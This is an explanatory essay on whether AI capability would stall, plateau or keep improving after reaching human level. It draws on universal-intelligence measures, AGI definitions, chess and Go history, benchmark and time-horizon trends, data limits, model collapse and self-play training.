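# After human-level AI: stall, plateau or continued improvement, and what calling AGI a phase transition means for preparation

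## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations treat AGI as a target for the next decade, and much public forecasting concerns when it will arrive. If AGI arrives, forecasters must still predict how AI capability will change after that.

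Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, whether AI progress will level off near human intelligence or continue to systems that can do more than whole organisations of people. They cannot rule out continued acceleration, which would make the arrival of AGI one transformation in a series. Their employer builds the kind of AI systems they discuss. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised the measure of intelligence behind the report's central idea, a continuum of machine intelligence that extends far beyond the human level.

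By December 2026, AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They had also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues still judge that current models are not general enough for AGI and are weak at continual learning (picking up new skills after training), handling very long inputs and planning robustly. In *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), some industry leaders told Axios that machines had begun to speed up their own development.

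### Four shapes for the curve

AI capability might stop improving at human level. It might pass that level and plateau later, either slightly above the best individual or far above any research institute. It might keep improving at roughly its previous pace. Or it might improve faster, because AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

A flat stretch in AI progress can be a stall or a plateau. A stall is a halt that later work might end. For example, training data might run short until someone finds a way to generate more. A plateau is a lasting levelling-off, at any level of capability. In a slowdown, capability still rises, but by less each year. On a chart, a stall and the start of a plateau look identical, and a severe slowdown can look like either for some time. Forecasters therefore need to know what is holding progress back and whether anyone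 can remove it.

The shape of the curve also depends on how capability responds to computing power. If each equal step in capability takes a tenfold increase in computing power, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to computing power, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider anything between those cases possible, and add a more extreme one, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but they note that in finite natural systems friction usually bends it into an S long before then. The same curve can therefore accelerate and later level off, so evidence of acceleration is not evidence against a later ceiling.

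### A scale with no human mark on it

Talk of levels above the human one needs a scale that does not take people as its unit. IQ will not do, because an IQ score only places someone relative to a population. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure, one that could cover machines many orders of magnitude apart. They began with an informal idea, that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

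Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

The symbols stand for the following:

- π is the agent. It can be anything that takes the history of its observations, rewards and actions so far and produces a next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly at random. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins.
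- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer can describe, chance included, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment with a ten-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers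 10 is marked correct, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns nearly full reward at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in nearly every environment.

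Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In the original paper, Legg and Hutter defend their incomputable definition by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but the definition still makes clear what statistical tests of randomness are for.

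The maximum score on this scale is attained, by construction, by AIXI, an agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)). It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Other agents can do better in particular environments, but none does better on the weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues point out that because AIXI is a method of learning, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together, not with a finished model, which has already learned from a great deal of data.

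Two objections raise doubts about the scale. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025, endorses the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weighting. Even someone who accepts the razor has to choose a reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the shortest programs, and a different choice can change how the agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly capable systems but conceded that they had no elegant solution. The second objection is that the scale averages over all computable worlds, including a vast number that no one cares about. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the set to tasks of present or future human interest, and they do not use the score literally.

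These objections weaken the score as a measure more than they weaken the idea of a continuum. A system that matched people at everything else and beat them at chess would rank above them under any weighting that counts chess at all. The idea also doesn't require the formula. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept and saw powerful AI as "a continuum rather than a discrete point".

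The continuum does not show how much room there is above the human level, because Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on their scale. They suspected it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses. Even if there is room above the human level, engineers may not be able to reach it, since brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for each equal gain in score. In practice, measurement still uses people as the reference point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, starts from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, which is more useful for measuring progress towards AGI than progress beyond it.

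### Where human level lies

Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI as two rough points on the continuum. AGI matches today's median individual on most cognitive tasks. ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It also takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could match an ASI at anything by first building one. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large team of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They dropped it, partly because AI assistance might keep people useful far into the superhuman range.

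No one could stage the ten-year contest, but it is useful because it sets the two thresholds far apart. A system that equals human experts at everything without surpassing them falls between the two.

Other writers put the AGI mark elsewhere. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a ladder:

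| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Genewein and colleagues identify their AGI with the Competent level, but the two match only roughly. The ladder compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Most adults cannot program, so the median person and the median programmer are very different standards, and a system could meet one years before the other. The ladder also has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade breadth by how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

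Legg set out his own scale in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (December 2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole human range, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, an essay from Keep the Future Human, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially everything, a standard no human meets. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while its contract with Microsoft reportedly sets the test at $100 billion in profits.

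Two forecasters who expect the same machines to be built over the same period can therefore still differ by several years on when AGI arrives, because they define it differently. The definition also affects what they expect afterwards. If AGI means expert performance in every field, much of the progress has to happen before AGI is reached, which makes a plateau soon after it easier to believe in.

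Real systems also do not reach a given level in every skill at once. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring each skill in standard deviations above or below a human baseline. In their worked example, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, against a human average of 6.24. This put it two standard deviations above the baseline, in roughly the top 3 per cent of expert humans. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 per cent, one standard deviation below. The average of the two results is half a standard deviation above human level, which does not reflect the model's performance on either task. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75 per cent on the puzzles but gained only a little in mathematics.

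Two benchmarks are weak evidence about models in general, and both models are now old. But the example shows how an uneven system reaches human level, with its weak skills getting to the median long after its strong ones have passed it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. A halt at human level would then mean that the weak skills stopped improving, while the strong ones might continue to improve.

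*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities, so nobody should expect the most capable machines to have the same mix. It proposes measuring how quickly a system acquires important new skills instead. This is a persuasive objection to AGI as an engineering goal, but the human level still matters to forecasters because it bears on when machines can replace people's work and when people can no longer check the machines' work.

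### Models, collectives and society

"Will AI progress continue after AGI?" can be a question about individual models, groups of models, or their effects on society. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

Progress in individual models depends on each new system outdoing the last. An AI collective, meaning many AI instances that work together on a problem, can improve even if the underlying model stays the same. Software copies perfectly, so the collective can become larger and better organised. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that combine people and AI, formally separates competence from coordination. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it outperforms every human in every productive domain, and "supercooperative" if the average output of an AI-only firm grows without bound as the firm grows. A highly competent model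 could still coordinate poorly if its copies got in each other's way.

Genewein and colleagues deliberately treat individual AI systems and groups of them together, and allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. They consider a plateau around human level unlikely, but make this claim only about groups and organisations of AI systems. Someone could accept it and still expect individual models to plateau.

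Effects on society can diverge from both. Even if the best models stopped improving, cheaper hardware and more efficient software would continue to spread what they can already do. Genewein and colleagues call the result Cognitive Industrialization, in which anyone can buy standardised, automated cognitive work as a commodity. Law, custom and cost may also keep a capable system out of use, so Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. The jasmi.news essay predicts that some company will one day declare AGI, people will argue fiercely over whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before.

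## Whether human level is a natural stopping point

Human intelligence is limited partly by how brains evolved. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at no more than about 100 metres a second. Computers don't have these constraints. Unless something else ties AI to human performance, the human level is an arbitrary place for progress to stop.

Humans reached human-level intelligence and did not then become far more intelligent, which seems to suggest that human level is a natural stopping point. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, on whether AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, mentions this case. It gives the usual explanation that people are limited by their hardware, since they cannot add neurons or run their brains faster. If that is the reason, the human plateau is only weak evidence that machines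 would plateau too. Human capability also kept rising after brains stopped changing much, because people accumulated tools and textbooks and divided up their work.

### What machines gain from more hardware

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve.

AI has two speed advantages over people. A language model can read several books in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs six hours for one book of 90,000 words. More hardware can also speed up an AI's internal processing, either by running each step faster or by running more steps side by side, and people cannot speed up their brains in either way. Running steps side by side helps only with problems that divide into parts, and the returns may diminish.

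Memory is the third. Current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this is close to the technical limit. More hardware can also enlarge working memory, the material a system can use at once.

The other three follow from an AI system being a program. It can move to a faster or more efficient computer, or run on several at once. It can make exact copies of itself, including everything it has learned. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but a second copy of a trained AI system needs only a computer to run on. Copies can also learn from each other's experience. One copy's record of what it saw and did can train the others, and copies with the same design can pool the numerical adjustments that learning makes to their networks. People have to compress what they learn into words first. Sharing still has limits,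 because a record of another copy's actions may leave out the knowledge that made those actions sensible.

More hardware makes a given method faster, but a faster system can still fail at the same problems. In almost every realistic domain, including chess, giving more computing power to a brute-force search achieves little. The large gains came from better ways of choosing what to search. Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware such as the brain could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. On this argument, a machine that exchanges data at enormous rates has less need to compress and might never learn to.

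### Limits on any system

Physics, logic and the pace of the outside world limit every intelligent system. Genewein and colleagues describe these limits but do not estimate how far above human ability they are. That distance varies greatly from one limit to another.

The physical limits on computation are far above the brain's level. Light travels about three million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, a computer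 at the limit could do about 7,000 times that many on the same power. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. These limits clearly would not stop AI at human level, though engineers may never get close to them.

Waiting for real-world results is a much tighter constraint. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, no matter how capable its designer is. If a ten-month project includes four months of waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking can shorten it only to four months, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Better experiments or simulations might cut the wait, but nobody can yet simulate organisms or economies precisely enough to replace most experiments. Even an ASI could not finish ten years of expert work in one year if the work included more than a year of unavoidable waiting.

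Incomplete knowledge also reduces the advantage of a better mind. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, yields a similar calculation. If a search doubles in size with each item added, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. But such results usually describe the worst case or the perfect answer. No computer will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an astronomically large tree of moves, but programs play superbly without that search. Some supposed limits are also unproven. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve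 a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst case. In 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of it.

There may therefore be enormous room for AI to surpass people in mathematics and programming, and much less in clinical medicine or long-range forecasting. Little else can be predicted from the limits. For example, we can't use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, because that depends on whether good approximate methods exist.

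### The argument from coincidence

AI progress will presumably stop at some level. Unless something ties that level to human ability, it would be a coincidence if it fell in the narrow range between weak and outstanding human performance.

We can estimate how unlikely the coincidence would be using effective compute, which is computing power adjusted so that an algorithm twice as efficient counts as twice the hardware. Suppose the ceiling could fall anywhere across twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute (a factor of a trillion), and the human range covers two of them (a factor of a hundred). If each order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the ceiling, the chance that it falls in the human range is 2/12, or one in six.

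These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either range. If the ceiling could fall anywhere across only six orders of magnitude, the chance doubles to one in three. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is also an assumption. Spreading it evenly over the raw amount of compute would put 90 per cent of it in the highest order and almost none in the human range. The chance also rises as AI approaches the human range. If that range begins after the third order of magnitude, and AI has passed the first three without stopping, nine orders remain and the chance becomes 2/9, or 22 per cent.

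The coincidence argument fails if some mechanism ties the ceiling to human performance. AI systems learn largely from human work, so they might be unable to form concepts that people lack. People also judge much of what AI systems produce, and governments might halt development because machines had caught up with people. If q is the probability that such a mechanism exists and holds AI at human level, the overall chance of AI stopping there is q + (1 − q)/6. This is 25 per cent if q is 0.1, and 58 per cent if q is 0.5. Anyone who thinks such a mechanism is likely will therefore find the argument weak, whatever ranges they use.

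AI's skills are uneven, so some may stop improving at human level while others continue. If five skills each had a one-in-six chance of reaching their ceiling in the human range, and the ceilings were independent, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 7,776, but the chance that at least one would is about 60 per cent. Real skills share hardware and training methods, so their ceilings will not be independent. Still, AI is much more likely to get stuck at human level in some skills than in all of them. Getting stuck in some could keep it short of ASI even if it were far better than people at most things.

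Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They find it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, though they grant that AI's dependence on human concepts gives the idea some support. Such a stall would require several insurmountable obstacles at once. One would have to hold individual models at human level, and another, such as a shortage of computing power or a failure to coordinate, would have to stop large numbers of them from achieving more together. They think it more likely that AI either levels off before AGI or passes fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They hold this view with low confidence and set aside an intelligence explosion, which they cannot rule out and which would make the transition much faster.

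Their reasoning is sound if the obstacles are independent, but it could fail if they share a cause. For example, a government that capped both the capability of models and the computing power available to run them would stop individual systems and groups from improving at the same time. It might well set those caps at human level.

### What happened in chess and Go

If human level were itself a barrier, progress in particular skills should slow near it. Chess and Go have long records of AI performance both below and above human level.

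In 1967 Mac Hack, an MIT program, became the first to beat a person in a chess tournament. It played like an ordinary amateur. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and by 2006 a program on a desktop computer could beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik. AI Impacts finds one sudden jump in the record of computer chess ratings, equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. It came in 2007, a decade after Deep Blue's victory. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600, against a human record of 2,882. The ratings are only roughly comparable because programs and people mostly play in separate pools, but a gap of 700 points would mean that the weaker side scored less than 2 per cent of the points.

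Go took longer. A program that Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968 could beat only beginners. In 2013 a program called Crazy Stone beat a professional, but with a four-stone head start. Three years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, on even terms. Programs had taken 48 years to cross the human range, and had covered much of the distance in the last three. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, trained for three days and then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

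Progress did not pause at the level of the best human players in either game. Programs that improve through self-play do eventually level off. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, as an example, but it levelled off far above any human player. Both games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without people and always tell whether it has won. Much other work has neither, so these games cannot show how AI will progress there.

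### What current measurements show

For AI in general, forecasters need a measure that stays useful as models improve. Individual benchmarks don't stay useful, because good models soon score near 100% on the easy ones and weak models score near zero on the hard ones.

The research group Epoch AI deals with this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a steepness α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is then:

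score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared if other models link their tests.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

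The index shows no levelling-off, but it has no human level marked on it, and its points may not measure equal amounts of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. A small gain on a benchmark might reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis concludes that nobody can properly test whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". This is a serious problem for detecting a slowdown, but less so for detecting a complete halt. Even a scale that only ranks models would show a halt, because new models would stop beating old ones on tests that still had room for improvement.

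METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how each model makes around eight attempts at each task. The researchers then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as:

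p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of under seven hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner.

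The original study estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is the best current evidence against a natural stop at human level, because the models caught up with skilled people in these areas and the trend accelerated.

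The exact figures are less certain. In February METR (2026) noted that its original set had too few long tasks to test the newest models, because most of the tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Human times for the longest tasks were often guesses. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to unusual machine-learning problems, put the same model at about 38 hours and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. The two sets of tasks give different levels, but both show rapid growth.

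Time horizons measured on work inside AI companies are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks being weighted towards tidy tasks that a computer can mark. A constant gap would delay AI reaching a given level but would not limit how far it could improve. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, so the fast doubling times may not hold for ordinary work.

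They may not carry over to judgement either. METR's November tests included more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but this improvement does not show whether AI will pass the human level on them as it has in coding.

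Time horizons have a further limit, which matters more as AI improves. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so they can't measure the difficulty of a task that no person can complete. A system that began solving such tasks would have gone beyond human ability, but its time horizon would not show it.

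## Whether learning from humans keeps AI near human level

If anything keeps AI near human level, it is probably the way AI learns. Language models begin by predicting text that people wrote, and they pick up concepts that people devised. People judge which of the models' answers are good, either directly or through tests they design. If models can't surpass the people they learn from in this way, AI should stop improving near human level rather than at some other level.

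A system that only imitates people can still outperform each of them. Suppose 101 chess players each find the best move 60 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. A program that always plays the move most of them would choose finds the best one about 98 per cent of the time. But if all the players share a blind spot, the program inherits it, and their games contain no examples of a strategy that none of them considered. To overcome these limits, a system needs data, concepts or feedback that people did not supply.

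### Running out of human text

Larger models need more training text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Researchers use the term "data wall" for the point at which suitable training data runs out. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and forecasts that training sets will reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

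A rough calculation shows where such dates come from. Training a model takes computing power proportional to its size times the amount of text. Developers get the best results by increasing both by the same factor, so four times the computing power calls for about twice the text. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If the amount doubles every year, it reaches the full stock a little over four years later, in 2028.

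The forecast period has begun and the best models are still improving. This is consistent with the forecast, which was about the supply of text, not capability. Developers have also changed what they train on. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often involve artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as the original text-prediction stage, or more. They expect a shortage of data to slow progress at most, provided that computing power can generate good substitutes.

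### Training on a model's own output

AI-written text is the obvious substitute for human text, but a model that learns only from its predecessor's output gets worse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand is about some rare subject, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them is about that subject is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the new model cannot learn about the subject or write about it, so no later model learns about it either. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer subjects, which can be lost in the same way.

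Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Rare material disappeared first, and later models made errors that the original model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every generation, the models deteriorated only slightly.

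Developers have no reason to discard the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared what happens when each generation's new data replaces the old data with what happens when it is added to the old data. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error stayed within about 1.64 times its starting value however many generations followed, because each new batch was a smaller share of the total.

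Accumulating data prevents decline, but it does not make a model better than its sources. To surpass them, the new data has to contain information the model doesn't already have. A program that checks the model's answers can add that information. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the program discards the 95 wrong ones, the next model can learn from the remaining five which methods work.

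### How AlphaZero improved without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied this principle to board games, starting from random play. It repeated the following steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each legal move a probability p and estimates the result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search explores several hundred continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates as likely or that have led to good positions. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide to the best move than p.
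3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the quantity (z − v)² − Σ π log p smaller. The first part shrinks as the estimate v approaches the real result, and the second as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search.
5. The improved network guides the next round of search.

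The fourth step is distillation. The network learns to produce in a single pass what previously took hundreds of search steps, so the next search starts from a higher level.

The gain from search can be very large. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's finished network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The team also trained a network on human experts' games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

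This loop depends on z, the result of the game, being correct. The rules of Go determine the correct result of every game with very little computation, even when no person could say which side was ahead. If the rules predictably awarded some games to the wrong player, the search would find the positions where that happened, and distillation would train the network to aim for them.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks applies the same idea to language models. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program runs the code, compares the answer or checks the proof. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed, so the tasks have to be near the limit of its ability. DeepMind's AlphaProof used this approach to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

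Checkers for this kind of work are rarely as dependable as the rules of Go, and their mistakes matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. If the model solves half its problems, 99.9 per cent of accepted answers are right, but if it solves one in ten thousand, only about 9 per cent are, and the model trains mostly on wrong answers. A checker good enough to bring a system up to human level could therefore be too unreliable to take it much further.

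### The abstraction barrier

Even unlimited data might not help an AI system that is limited to human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposed the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. A computer manipulates symbols, but Lerchner argues that only a being with experience can establish what they stand for in the physical world. For example, someone had to identify temperature from sensations of warmth and the movement of liquids in glass tubes before anyone could calculate with it, while AI systems receive such concepts ready-made.

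*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends the philosophical argument behind this, explains that Lerchner mainly argued against the idea that AI systems could be conscious. Two very different machines can perform the same computation, so the computation cannot be the same thing as either machine. It is an abstract category, and on this view someone outside the machines has to decide which physical systems belong to it.

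Even if that is correct about consciousness, it doesn't imply a limit on discovery. Researchers can test whether a new concept improves predictions without settling whether the system that produced it experiences anything. The hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about today's methods. Current models learn most of their concepts from text and may have no good way of extracting others from observations.

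Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That seems right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, many generations of scientists and much better instruments. The thought experiment compares one model with a whole civilisation, so it does not show that the model would be worse than a person.

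In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that a fairer comparison would be to give a model everything people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The model would already have special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts that language models would fail to come up with the assumptions behind general relativity. Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy attributes general relativity to abduction, because Einstein had very few observations that pointed to the theory and deduction cannot supply its own premises. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive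 their consequences, but calls language models "structurally incapable" of producing the assumptions.

One historical example cannot prove that kind of impossibility. Zahavy also proposes overcoming the barrier by giving AI systems models of the physical world that combine several senses and obey physical laws. If that worked, the barrier would stall the current approach but not cause a permanent plateau.

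### Models that have never heard of Einstein

Researchers can't run Hassabis's test by asking a modern model to ignore what it has learned, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity, in which someone in a closed lift cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the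 idea of light quanta. It did not develop this suggestion, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics.

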